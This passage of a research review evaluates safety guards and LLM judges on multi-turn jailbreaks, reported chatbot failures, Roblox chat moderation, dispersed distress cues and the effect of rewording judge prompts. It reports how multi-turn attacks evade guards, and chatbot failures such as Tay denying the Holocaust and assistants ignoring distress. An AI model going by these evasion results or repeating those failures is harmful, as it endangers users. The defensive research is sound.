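| Qwen3-4B, untrained | full conversation and proposed reply | 29.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | full conversation and proposed reply | 21.3% | 17.4% |
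| GPT-5.2 | user's messages only | 58.8% | 35.2% |
| TurnGate | full conversation and proposed reply | 82.3% | 16.6% |

Llama Guard missed 99.8% of the harmful conversations even though it had their full history. It almost never flagged the harmless ones either, so its default threshold may have been far too high for this material. Shen and colleagues used only its verdicts, which don't show whether it scored harmful conversations higher than harmless ones. Qwen3Guard flagged far more conversations, including about two harmless ones for every three harmful ones.

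TurnGate did much better, but half of its successful interventions came before the critical turn. Intervening that early prevents the harm but cuts off the conversation sooner than Shen and colleagues consider necessary. TurnGate also stopped one in six harmless conversations. These were designed to resemble the harmful ones, so the rate for ordinary traffic is probably lower.

The figures for GPT-5.2 don't fit Shen and colleagues' argument for including the replies. When the model received only the user's messages, the gap between the shares of harmful and harmless conversations it stopped was 24 points. With the replies included, the gap was 4 points. The two runs used different instructions, so the replies may not have caused the drop. The main comparison doesn't include a version of TurnGate trained only on the user's messages, so it doesn't show how much the replies contribute.

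TurnGate's training and test conversations also came from the same automated attacker. When Shen and colleagues trained it only on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity, it missed 50.3% of harmful conversations, compared with 20.8% when trained on cybersecurity. A live attacker that could change its approach after a block succeeded on about 26% of goals with one round of attempts and nearly 68% with five.

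Li and colleagues also hold replies back in *SpecGuard*, but they use written rules instead of a trained verdict. Their system first records which of fifteen facts hold at each turn, such as "the user has established a harmful objective" or "the chatbot has provided procedural detail". Ten rules, written in a logic of sequences, then specify forbidden combinations of these facts. In this logic, F means "at some point" and X means "at the next turn", so F(p ∧ Xq) is true if fact p holds at some turn and fact q holds at the next.

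Four rules concern a single turn and six concern neighbouring turns, although some facts carry information forward from earlier in the conversation. Every rule requires substantive help from the chatbot, so an attack it refuses doesn't trigger an alarm. When a rule applies, the system can show a reviewer the turns and facts responsible, which a classifier's score can't do. Li and colleagues report better detection than open-source guards, with false positives under control. The rules can only be as reliable as the step that extracts the facts, because they can't correct a misread message.

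### Training on compressed conversations

If a guard rereads the history after every turn, the total number of tokens it reads grows faster than the conversation. With U tokens in each user message and R in each reply, the guard reads (U + R) × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n turns. For ten turns with 100 tokens in each message and reply, it reads 11,000 tokens, although the conversation contains only 2,000. Storing earlier calculations can avoid some of the repeated work.

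To reduce computation, Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, discarded the chatbot's replies and put the user's messages into a list. This shortened an average conversation from about 3,100 tokens to between 170 and 290. Kim trained three guards on 779 conversations, either in full or in one of three compressed formats, and tested them on 2,037 samples from SafeDialBench, a collection of multi-turn attacks. The table shows the percentage of unsafe samples each guard caught, averaged over three training runs.

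| Guard | Full conversation | Hyphenated list | Numbered list | Python-style code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

Compression helped in one of the nine combinations and hurt in the other eight. Kim emphasises the successful one, in which Qwen3Guard's detection rate rose by 38.9 points while its input shrank by about 95%. But Qwen3Guard's detection rate was 93.8% with a hyphenated list and 33.6% with a numbered list of the same messages. This suggests that the training was unstable or that the guard learned something about the format.

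Other details call for caution. The successful combination used different random seeds from the rest, and Qwen3Guard's result with full conversations was exactly 54.9% in all three runs, while the other guards' results varied. Kim gives no false-positive rate for SafeDialBench, so a guard that flagged nearly everything would score very well. On a smaller test with 93 harmless conversations, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of them and caught 98% of attacks in all three compressed formats. That test doesn't include the Qwen3Guard combination, and Llama Guard did far worse on SafeDialBench.

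### Why the history may not help

The instruction may be part of the problem, because it usually asks about the last message, as it did in the TRACE experiment. Miah and colleagues didn't compare this wording with a request to judge the whole conversation, so its effect remains unknown. Shen and colleagues ran the closest test, but they changed the training labels, not the instruction. Qwen3-4B trained with one label per conversation missed 8.9% of harmful conversations but stopped 39.1% of harmless ones. After ordinary training on turn-by-turn labels, it missed 73.8% and stopped 7.0%. What a detector learns to judge clearly matters, though much of this difference could arise because the conversation-level labels made the model stricter.

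There is better evidence that a lack of multi-turn examples in training contributes to guards' failures. TurnGate was trained from Qwen3-4B, and both models were tested on the same conversations and proposed replies. After training, the share of harmful conversations stopped in time rose from 29.2% to 82.3%, and the share of harmless ones stopped fell from 24.7% to 16.6%. Greater strictness can't explain an improvement in both. TurnGate did worse on an unfamiliar subject, which suggests that some of the gain came from learning this particular material, but it still stopped about half of the harmful conversations there.

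A long conversation could also dilute the evidence, if one revealing message counts for little among many harmless ones. Hu and colleagues tested a version of this by replacing their second network with a simple average of the turns. Detection fell from 92.1% to 75.6%, and false alarms rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. Averaging does lose evidence, but a guard such as Llama Guard doesn't average turns this way.

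The summaries in Shen and colleagues' experiment are more relevant to ordinary guards. If length were the main obstacle, a short summary should have helped, but Llama Guard still missed 99.0% of harmful conversations and Qwen3Guard missed slightly more than before. Qwen3-4B wrote the summaries and may have left out details that mattered. Even so, dilution is unlikely to fully explain these failures.

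A guard might also continue the conversation instead of judging it, since its underlying language model was first trained to continue text. None of these experiments measured how often that happens. Some evaluation software, including Kim's, only searches the guard's output for the word "unsafe", so it would count a chatty reply, or any other output in the wrong format, as "safe". Some of the low detection rates for compressed conversations could therefore be formatting failures. Counting the outputs that contain neither verdict would show whether they are.

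Finally, Shen and colleagues point out that a curious user and an attacker can send the same sequence of questions. If the replies are also identical, no detector can tell the two apart from the conversation history, and the operator has to decide how many harmless users to interrupt to stop one attacker.

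## Reported incidents and everyday conversations

Attack collections test guards against people trying to defeat them, but chatbots also fail when nobody is attacking. *RealHarm*, a 2025 study of publicly reported chatbot failures, attributes 15% of incidents to deliberate abuse, 9% to technical faults and the other 76% to flaws in the language model.

### Public failures of chatbots

The RealHarm team reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 for which all or much of the conversation was public. They also made a corrected version of each conversation. They kept the user's messages the same, and GPT-4o drafted new chatbot replies without the misbehaviour, which the team then edited. A good guard model would flag the original and pass the corrected version.

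They ran both sets through ten moderation systems and three general models. The five moderation systems that accept history received each conversation turn by turn but judged only the last message or exchange. The other five scored messages one at a time, under the any-turn rule.

| System | Input | Failures flagged (of 68) | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | single messages | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
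| LangChain evaluator | single messages | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | single messages | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | single messages | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Perspective API | single messages | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| Lakera | history | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| Granite Guardian | history | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | history | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Mistral Moderation | history | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) |
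| ShieldGemma | history | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) |
| GPT-4o | whole conversation | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | whole conversation | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | whole conversation | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |

The last column gives false alarms as a share of the 68 corrected conversations. The paper's own "FPR" column gives the share of a system's flags that were wrong, so Llama Guard's 12 false alarms appear there as 29%.

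On average, the five systems with history flagged 45% of the failures and 27% of the corrected versions, compared with 43% and 13% for the five without it. But the groups consist of different products, and those without history range from 7 to 52 detections, so replacing one product in either group could reverse the result.

The test also gave the message-level systems both the user's and the chatbot's messages for the original failures, but only the chatbot's messages for the corrected versions. Suppose a user insults a chatbot and the chatbot insults the user back. A filter that reacts only to the user's insult gets credit for detecting the failure. In the corrected version, it doesn't receive that insult, so it can't raise the false alarm it would raise in a deployment that checks both sides.

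With 68 conversations, each one changes a score by about 1.5 percentage points, and Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), who built RealHarm, warn against treating it as a quantitative benchmark. The corrected replies may also be easy to recognise by their style, since GPT-4o drafted them all while the originals came from many different chatbots. The team works for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems and benefits if operators conclude that guards are not enough.

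### Missing context and missing policy coverage

A guard model can miss a harmful reply because it lacks the context or because its policy doesn't forbid that kind of harm. Adding conversation history can fix only the first problem.

In one RealHarm conversation, from 2016, a user asked Microsoft's chatbot Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay replied that "it was made up". The reply alone could be about a film or a rumour, but the question makes it clear that Tay was denying the Holocaust, which a policy on hate speech can cover. In another conversation, Meta's BlenderBot falsely described a Dutch politician as a terrorist. The whole accusation is in one reply, and nothing earlier in the conversation shows that it is false, so a guard would need a rule against false statements and a reliable source of facts to catch it.

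Misinformation accounts for more than a third of the incidents in RealHarm, and a guard designed to detect toxic language would miss most of it even if it saw the earlier conversation. Other failures, such as an unauthorised promise of a free product, mattered mainly to the company running the chatbot. To catch some failures, a guard needs both context and a suitable rule. For example, if a user mentions having more questions and the chatbot politely says goodbye, the mistake is visible only in context, and few safety policies forbid ending a conversation too soon.

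The team addressed both problems at once for the three general models by giving them Llama Guard's template with RealHarm's own ten categories of harm and asking them to judge the whole conversation. These models did much better than most of the guards, but the extra context, the new categories and the models' general ability could all have contributed.

The result for LangChain's evaluator suggests that conversation history wasn't the main reason. The evaluator also relies on a general language model, but it scored each message separately and still caught more failures, with fewer false alarms, than any of the five systems with history. Its false-alarm figure makes it look better than it is, because it never received the users' messages from the corrected versions. A cleaner test would run GPT-4o twice with the same ten categories, once on single messages and once on whole conversations.

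A single guard can also handle some rules much better than others. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset for testing guards against specific policies, includes 27 rules based on the European Union's AI Act. Llama Guard 2's F1 on these rules ranged from 0.05 to 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some rules may be harder to apply, but an average over all 27 would hide the ones on which the guard scores near zero.

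### What a chat filter left visible

Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, filters chat between players and replaces forbidden text with hash marks. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines what the filter misses. The researchers recorded 336 hours of public chat in four games and used software to convert the recordings into about 2 million messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked text in about 4% of the messages.

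They divided the messages into 38,856 "conversations" of 50 lines each. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models labelled 5,208 of these "absolutely unsafe" on a four-step scale. The paper also gives a total of 7,254, which counts a conversation once for each category of harm it falls under.

Some harm appears only when messages are read together. In one exchange, a player says they want to see another player, who describes two cars at their location and asks for an address. The first player then says they want to meet that day. The filter masked only one message in the published excerpt, and most of the others would look ordinary alone. Users also split forbidden text on purpose. After the filter masked what was probably a request for a phone number, one user typed the word "number" in two pieces on consecutive lines. Splitting was the most common evasion in a separate review of 94 users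 whose messages the filter had masked before.

But some of these messages could have been caught without the conversation history. Profanity was the largest category, and most of the published examples are misspelled swear words that fit on one line. A message-level filter with a better vocabulary could catch many of them. The instructions for gpt-oss were also strict, classing mild swearing and sharing a YouTube username as "absolutely unsafe", so some of the filter's apparent misses could reflect a difference in policy.

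To check the labels, two annotators read 2,000 conversations and settled their disagreements by discussion. After excluding 33 that were not in English, they judged 287 unsafe and 1,680 safe. The model caught 71% of the unsafe conversations, but only about 32% of its flags were correct, so it also flagged roughly a quarter of the safe ones. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because the worked examples in its instructions came from the same 2,000 conversations.

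That check counted every label except "absolutely safe" as a flag. For the main results, Kaushik and colleagues used only the "absolutely unsafe" label, which should produce fewer false alarms. They reviewed 440 cases with this label by hand and confirmed 322, or 73%. The confirmed share ranged from 49% for sexual content to 93% for attempts to move the conversation to another platform. They describe their findings as a lower bound because the model missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations in the earlier check. That description is reasonable for the harm they confirmed by hand, but the total of 5,208 could be too high because it includes many false alarms.

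The study didn't run gpt-oss on the same messages one at a time, so it can't show how much the surrounding lines helped. The model also had other advantages over the filter. The filter has to act before a message appears, so it is probably much smaller than gpt-oss and can't use later lines to interpret earlier ones. On the other hand, the chat window shows messages from everyone on the server, up to 48 players in one of the games, so a block of 50 lines could mix several unrelated conversations.

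The study also could not observe everything Roblox does with its chat data. Roblox (2025) describes a separate system, Sentinel, that analyses chat in one-minute snapshots, combines the results over time and refers worrying patterns to human analysts. A message that stayed visible may still have led to an investigation.

### Distress mentioned in passing

A user who asks a chatbot for help with everyday tasks may mention poor sleep in one message and loss of appetite in another. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested whether assistants respond as strongly to such remarks when they are spread across a conversation as when they appear together. The experiment tested assistants rather than guard models, but it controlled the content of the conversations much better than the RealHarm and Roblox studies did.

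Peart and colleagues wrote nine scenarios with the help of three community mental health support workers, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of severity. Each scenario has five cues. In the mildest depression scenario, for example, the user mentions keeping to themselves, brain fog, little appetite, low motivation and poor sleep. They placed these cues in conversations with 21 scripted user messages about a weekend trip, a photo caption, a meal and a budget. The "concentrated" version has all five cues in message 21, while the "dispersed" version has one each in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. In both versions, the assistant has received all five cues by its last reply.

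Two of the support workers set the minimum acceptable response for each scenario, ranging from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and Peart and colleagues used the weaker response in the other three. Spreading out the cues changed the expected response in only one scenario, for one of the two workers. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each model met this minimum. The study covered more than 7,400 conversations and also included a control version without cues.

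| Model | Cues together | Cues dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 41 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26 | 4 |

All six models did worse with dispersed cues even though every cue was in their input, so having the history did not ensure that they used it. Peart and colleagues had edited the concentrated cues to read naturally as one message. To check whether this difference in wording explained the gap, they repeated the test with the dispersed cues copied word for word. The gap narrowed for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 but remained in all six models.

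The results also help to distinguish failing to combine cues from applying a weaker standard of response. Llama 4 Maverick fell short in 74% of conversations even with all the cues in one message, so most of its failures can't be due to scattered information. GPT-5.5 fell short in 41% with the cues together and 97% with them dispersed, so dispersion accounts for more than half of its failures. Peart and colleagues suggest that developers' guidelines may play a part, because some give more weight than others to concerns the user hasn't asked about. If so, a model might detect the cues and still carry on with the task, but their experiment didn't test this.

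Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged only the reply to message 21. It received that message and the reply, answered four yes-or-no questions about the strength of the response, and had to quote the reply to support each "yes". The paper's first author independently scored 80 replies without seeing the user's messages, and those scores agreed closely with the judge's. The weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.93. This check matters because the judge could easily infer the condition from the number of cues in the message, and because it comes from the same family as the two best-scoring models.

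Scoring only the last reply may exaggerate the effect of dispersion. If a model recommended seeing a doctor at turn 11 and didn't repeat the advice at turn 21, it got no credit. Models did sometimes react early. One declined to help plan the trip because of severe cues in the first message. Scoring all 21 replies would show how often models that seemed to fail had already responded to the cues.

The study doesn't measure false alarms on harmless remarks. Because the standard sets only a minimum, a model that told every tired user to see a doctor would score well. Claude Opus 5 put safety before the task in 92% of concentrated conversations, and these must include some where the support workers expected only a gentle suggestion. Peart and colleagues recommend adding conversations in which mild remarks don't add up to anything worrying.

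The models also never received message 21 without the earlier turns, so the value of the history itself remains unknown. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment on suicide risk by Liu and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to measuring it. Three assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when they received the user messages as separate prompts, 50.0% when they received the same messages as a five-turn conversation, and 87.5% when the messages were combined into one prompt. Compared with separate prompts, having the earlier turns as history added about 8 percentage points, while combining the messages added about 46. The combined prompt also told the assistants to consider all the earlier statements, which may account for part of the larger gain.

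## Experiments that reword the judge's instructions

Researchers can test how much a safety judge's instructions matter by having it score the same stored replies several times, changing only the wording of the instructions. Because the target model's replies stay the same, any change in its measured harmful-response rate comes from the judge.

### Twelve prompts for one judge

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, ran this test on HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. Six chatbots each answered every request once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies under twelve prompts. That produced 28,812 judgments, of which Zhang discarded the 4.6% that the software couldn't read.

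All twelve prompts defined a reply as harmful if it gave specific, actionable information that would enable the requested behaviour, and as harmless if it refused, changed the subject or stayed general. In half the prompts, Zhang told the judge to break the reply into separate claims and check each one. In the other half, Zhang asked for a single overall verdict. Half the prompts in each group also gave the judge a persona, such as a senior safety evaluator. This made four types of prompt, and Zhang wrote three versions of each.

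The table gives each chatbot's lowest and highest harmful-response rates. The last column is the largest difference between versions of a single type.

| Target model | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Swing (points) | Swing within one type (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
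| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The type of prompt mattered less than the wording. The rate averaged 13.6% when the prompt asked for an overall verdict and 10.7% when it asked the judge to check each claim. It averaged 12.9% without a persona and 11.4% with one.

The judge labelled 20.3% of DeepSeek's replies harmful when its prompt began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and 37.5% when another prompt of the same type began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". Most readers would take these as the same instruction. But the opening sentence may not be the whole cause of the difference, because Zhang published only the opening instructions in full, and the messages that presented each reply may also have differed.

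For five of the six chatbots, the third version of each type gave the highest rate. Zhang suggests that its persona, a "seasoned content safety specialist", made the judge stricter. But the third version was also the strictest for those chatbots when it had no persona, so something else must contribute.

The ranking of the chatbots changed much less than their rates. The mean Kendall's tau between prompts was 0.89. Six chatbots form 15 pairs, so switching prompts reversed the order of fewer than one pair on average. DeepSeek was the least safe under every prompt.

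The reversals mostly involved chatbots with similar rates. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two of the twelve prompts produced opposite rankings for a pair of chatbots. This happened in 83.6% of the samples for GLM-5 and Sonnet, and in 67.9% for Kimi and Sonnet. Zhang calls MiniMax's position as the safest model stable, but the published reversal rate for MiniMax and GPT-4.1 is 51.5%.

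Both of the least stable pairs include Sonnet, which was judging its own replies. If it favours them, its place in the ranking could be wrong under every prompt, although this wouldn't explain the swings of the other five chatbots. Zhang also had no human labels, so we can't tell from the experiment whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to DeepSeek's true rate.

A second run used three judge models, but it didn't separate the effect of the model from that of the wording. GLM-5 had the highest average harmful-response rate, 14.2%, but it was also the only judge given the third versions of the instructions. In the main run, Sonnet averaged about 17% with those versions and about 10% with the rest, so the wording alone could explain GLM-5's higher rate.

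### Copyright supplies most of the swing

HarmBench covers seven categories of harm, and the wording had a large effect on only one. The table's last column multiplies each category's swing by its share of the 400 requests, which gives the most that the category could add to the overall swing.

| Category | Requests | Swing (points) | Largest contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 39.6 | 9.9 |
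| Misinformation | 65 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| General harm | 22 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 400 | | 12.6 |

Copyright accounts for about 9.9 of at most 12.6 points. The total could be lower because the categories may not all have reached their highest and lowest rates under the same prompts.

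This calculation assumes that the category figures combine all six chatbots. Zhang doesn't state this, but the published rates support it. Averaged over the six chatbots, the harmful-response rate ran from 5.7% to 17.6%, a swing of 11.9 points, which is just under the limit. The chatbots' separate swings average 13.4 points, which is over the limit, so the category figures can't be averages of separate swings. The contributions are still approximate, because Zhang's mean category rates imply an overall rate of 9.4%, while the chatbots' rates average 12.2%.

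For the 300 requests that don't concern copyright, rewording the judge's instructions changed the average rate by at most about 3.5 points. A laboratory that tests for help with weapons or hacking can therefore expect a much smaller effect than the headline figure of 24.2 points. The rates for individual chatbots may have changed more than the average. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could account for at most 25 points of DeepSeek's swing, and only if the judge reversed its verdict on every copyright reply. Some of DeepSeek's other replies probably changed label too.

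The shared definition of harm may explain why verdicts on copyright were so unstable. "Specific, actionable information" fits a recipe for poison, but it doesn't clearly cover a page copied from a novel. Zhang also notes that many replies in this category are open to dispute, for example when the chatbot paraphrases a protected text. When the definition fits poorly and the reply is disputable, a judge has little besides the wording of its instructions to base a verdict on.

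### Self-agreement as the baseline

A judge can change its verdict even when its input stays the same. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely word, but small differences in how a provider's servers run the calculation can still change the output.

Self-agreement measures this random variation. Suppose a judge repeats its own verdict on 95% of replies when given identical input, and on 93% when the wording of its instructions changes. Rewording then lowers agreement by 2 percentage points. Without the self-agreement baseline, the drop would appear to be 7 points.

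Zhang ran each prompt only once, at temperature 0, so the HarmBench experiment has no such baseline. Random variation still can't plausibly explain a 24-point swing, because random changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out in the overall rate. It could explain part of the 2.1-point swing for GPT-4.1.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured random variation in verdicts by asking two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, to pick the better of two good answers. Each judge repeated each of 29 comparisons 50 times at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a comparison went against its own majority. Verdicts were nearly always consistent on about half the comparisons and split almost evenly on a few. At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

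Yagubyan then tried a second prompt on ten of the comparisons, with 20 repeats per prompt. Two judges each gave a majority verdict on every comparison, and 5 of these 20 verdicts changed under the second prompt. Using majorities removes much of the random variation, but a majority can still change by chance when a judge is evenly split. The second prompt also told the judge to work step by step, so the test changed the method as well as the wording.

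### JudgeSense

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built self-agreement into a much larger test, with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge received an item twice with one wording and twice with another. For example, one prompt asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and its partner asked "Is the following statement accurate?" The effect of rewording is

agreement between the two wordings − self-agreement,

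so a negative number means that rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did. When Claude Haiku rated how well summaries hold together, it repeated its own rating on 99.8% of them but matched it on only 79.2% after rewording. Its effect is −20.6 points.

| Task | Possible answers | Judges counted | Mean effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | −18.1 |
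| Decide whether a statement is true | yes or no | 24 | −5.7 |
| Pick the response people preferred | A or B | 20 | −4.5 |
| Pick the more relevant passage | A or B | 24 | −3.4 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues set 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice, after seeing some of the results. Because judges from the same company tend to behave alike, the researchers treated their results as related rather than independent evidence. With that adjustment, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above 2 points.

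Coherence showed the largest drop, partly because a five-point scale offers more ways to disagree. Grouping the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3) shrank the effect from −18.1 to −7.4 points. A safety verdict usually has two options, so the smaller figure is the better guide, although none of the four tasks concerns safety. The A-or-B tasks balanced the order of the two answers. In one family of judges, stability did not rise steadily with model size.

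The test assumes that both wordings call for the same judgement. An automated audit confirmed that the two wordings in each pair allowed the same answers and that "yes" meant the same thing in both, but no independent person checked whether they were equivalent. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version in which one prompt reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that followed it correctly would have looked unstable.

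Subtracting self-agreement also has a drawback. Suppose a judge labels a reply harmful with probability p under one wording and q under another. For a two-way verdict, the expected loss of agreement works out as

(p − q)².

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, the loss is only 0.04, or 4 points. A judge that always gave its more likely answer would return "harmful" under the first wording and "harmless" under the second, and the loss would be 100 points. So random variation can hide a judge's sensitivity to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out results where self-agreement was below 90%, which is why the table doesn't count all 25 judges for any task.

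### Response laws

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem. One judge might have a 50% chance of choosing answer A under every prompt, while another always chooses A under half the prompts and always chooses B under the other half. Both choose A half the time on average, but only the second judge's choice depends on the wording. A "response law" distinguishes them because it describes how a judge's probabilities are spread across prompts.

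Researchers have to estimate those probabilities from a few repeated calls. If a judge answers at random, its results under two prompts will differ by chance, which makes it look sensitive to wording. Feng and colleagues derived a correction for this and applied it to more than a million verdicts from six judges. The correction lowered Qwen3.6's sensitivity score from 0.025 to 0.005 and Gemma 3's from 0.019 to 0.018, so Gemma 3 then looked more sensitive than Qwen3.6. This reversal is less certain if we allow for the choice of test items, because the interval for the difference then just includes zero.

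They also lowered the temperature of a Qwen judge from 1 to 0. The random part of its variation fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the part due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054, a factor of 4.79. The uncorrected score for wording stayed at 0.055, so it did not reflect the increase.

A simple mathematical model explains the result. A judge that chooses "A" 60% of the time under one prompt and 40% under another at temperature 1 would choose it 98% and 2% of the time at temperature 0.1. Lowering the temperature makes the judge's verdicts more consistent under each prompt, but it also turns a slight preference into a nearly fixed verdict. Safety researchers often set the temperature to 0 so that others can reproduce their results, as Zhang did. If safety judges behave like Qwen, this makes the wording of the prompt matter more. However, Feng and colleagues tested only judges that compare pairs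 of answers, not judges that give safety verdicts.

### Reworded safety policies

One study does combine safety verdicts with a baseline for random variation. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a written safety policy and records of what AI agents had done. They then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, for instance by restructuring sentences, swapping synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the original's scope, exceptions and strictness.

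They also replaced a strict version of the policy with a lenient one, which should change some verdicts. The figures are percentages of verdicts, and the middle column gives the changes beyond those that occurred on identical reruns.

| Judge | Changed on identical reruns | Extra changes after equivalent rewrites | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 61.5 |
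| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

Most of GPT-5.4 mini's verdict changes were random, so without the baseline it would have looked like one of the judges most sensitive to wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge in the test, had no changes beyond the baseline. The most disruptive rewrite moved the exceptions, which changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts.

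The lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of the 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. Rewrites that kept the policy's meaning had a real but much smaller effect. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react about as strongly to such rewrites as to actual changes in policy.

Their rewrites also had less effect than Zhang's prompts, for three likely reasons. They checked that the rewrites were equivalent, which Zhang did not report doing. Their material was agent behaviour and did not include HarmBench's copyright requests. They also compared each rewrite with one original, whereas a swing is the gap between the two most extreme of twelve prompts, which is usually larger than the gap between a given pair.

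### Does wording move the threshold?

These effects probably occur because wording shifts the judge's implicit threshold for calling a reply harmful. A stricter-sounding prompt lowers that threshold. Only borderline replies, which fall between the old and new thresholds, change labels.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the threshold from the ability to tell two kinds of item apart. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses its standard formulas:

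d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

For a judge, H is the true-positive rate and FA is the false-positive rate. The function z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge separates harmful from harmless replies better, and a lower c means it flags more readily.

The judge from the worked example at the start flagged 69% of harmful replies and 11% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.72. If a new wording lowers the threshold until the judge flags 20% of harmless replies, and d′ stays the same, it will flag about 81% of harmful ones. In a set of 1,000 replies, 100 of them harmful, the measured harmful-response rate would rise from 16.8% to 26.1%, although the judge is no better or worse at recognising harm.

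Several results fit this account. Zhang's third versions raised the rate for five of the six chatbots, as a lower threshold would, and most of the change was in copyright, where many replies are debatable. In Yagubyan's test, the second prompt mainly affected comparisons that were already close. In JudgeSense, when rewording changed a coherence rating, it usually moved the rating by only one point.

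Indirect evidence also suggests that instructions affect strictness more than accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten models to mark 600 answers as correct or incorrect. More detailed prompts barely changed the models' accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but the share of their errors that involved accepting a wrong answer fell by 28.9 points. At that accuracy, a model makes about 21 errors in 600 answers, so the drop amounts to about six answers. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found the pattern its title describes in chatbots deciding whether to refuse a request. A refusal resembles a safety verdict, but those chatbots were answering users, not judging replies.

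Other results don't fit a simple shift in the judge's threshold. If a prompt only made the judge stricter, the judge should flag at least as many replies from every chatbot as before. In Zhang's experiment, asking for an overall verdict raised DeepSeek's average rate but lowered MiniMax's. For example, one persona prompt that told the judge to check each claim gave 15.3% for DeepSeek and 2.6% for MiniMax, while the matching prompt for an overall verdict gave 29.0% and 0.5%. MiniMax's rates are based on a handful of replies, so random variation may have contributed. Still, the two kinds of prompt may have led the judge to look for different things.

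Weng and colleagues' results are also hard to explain by a shifting threshold, which should mainly affect ambiguous cases. In their sample from one benchmark, half the cases were clear, meaning that strict and lenient human labels agreed, and half were ambiguous. Equivalent rewrites changed an extra 3.3% of Claude Haiku's verdicts on the clear cases, compared with 3.6% on the whole sample. For DeepSeek, the figures were 3.7% and 3.6%. A shifting threshold could still explain these results if cases that are clear to people are close to the judge's threshold, but confirming that would require measuring the judge's own uncertainty.

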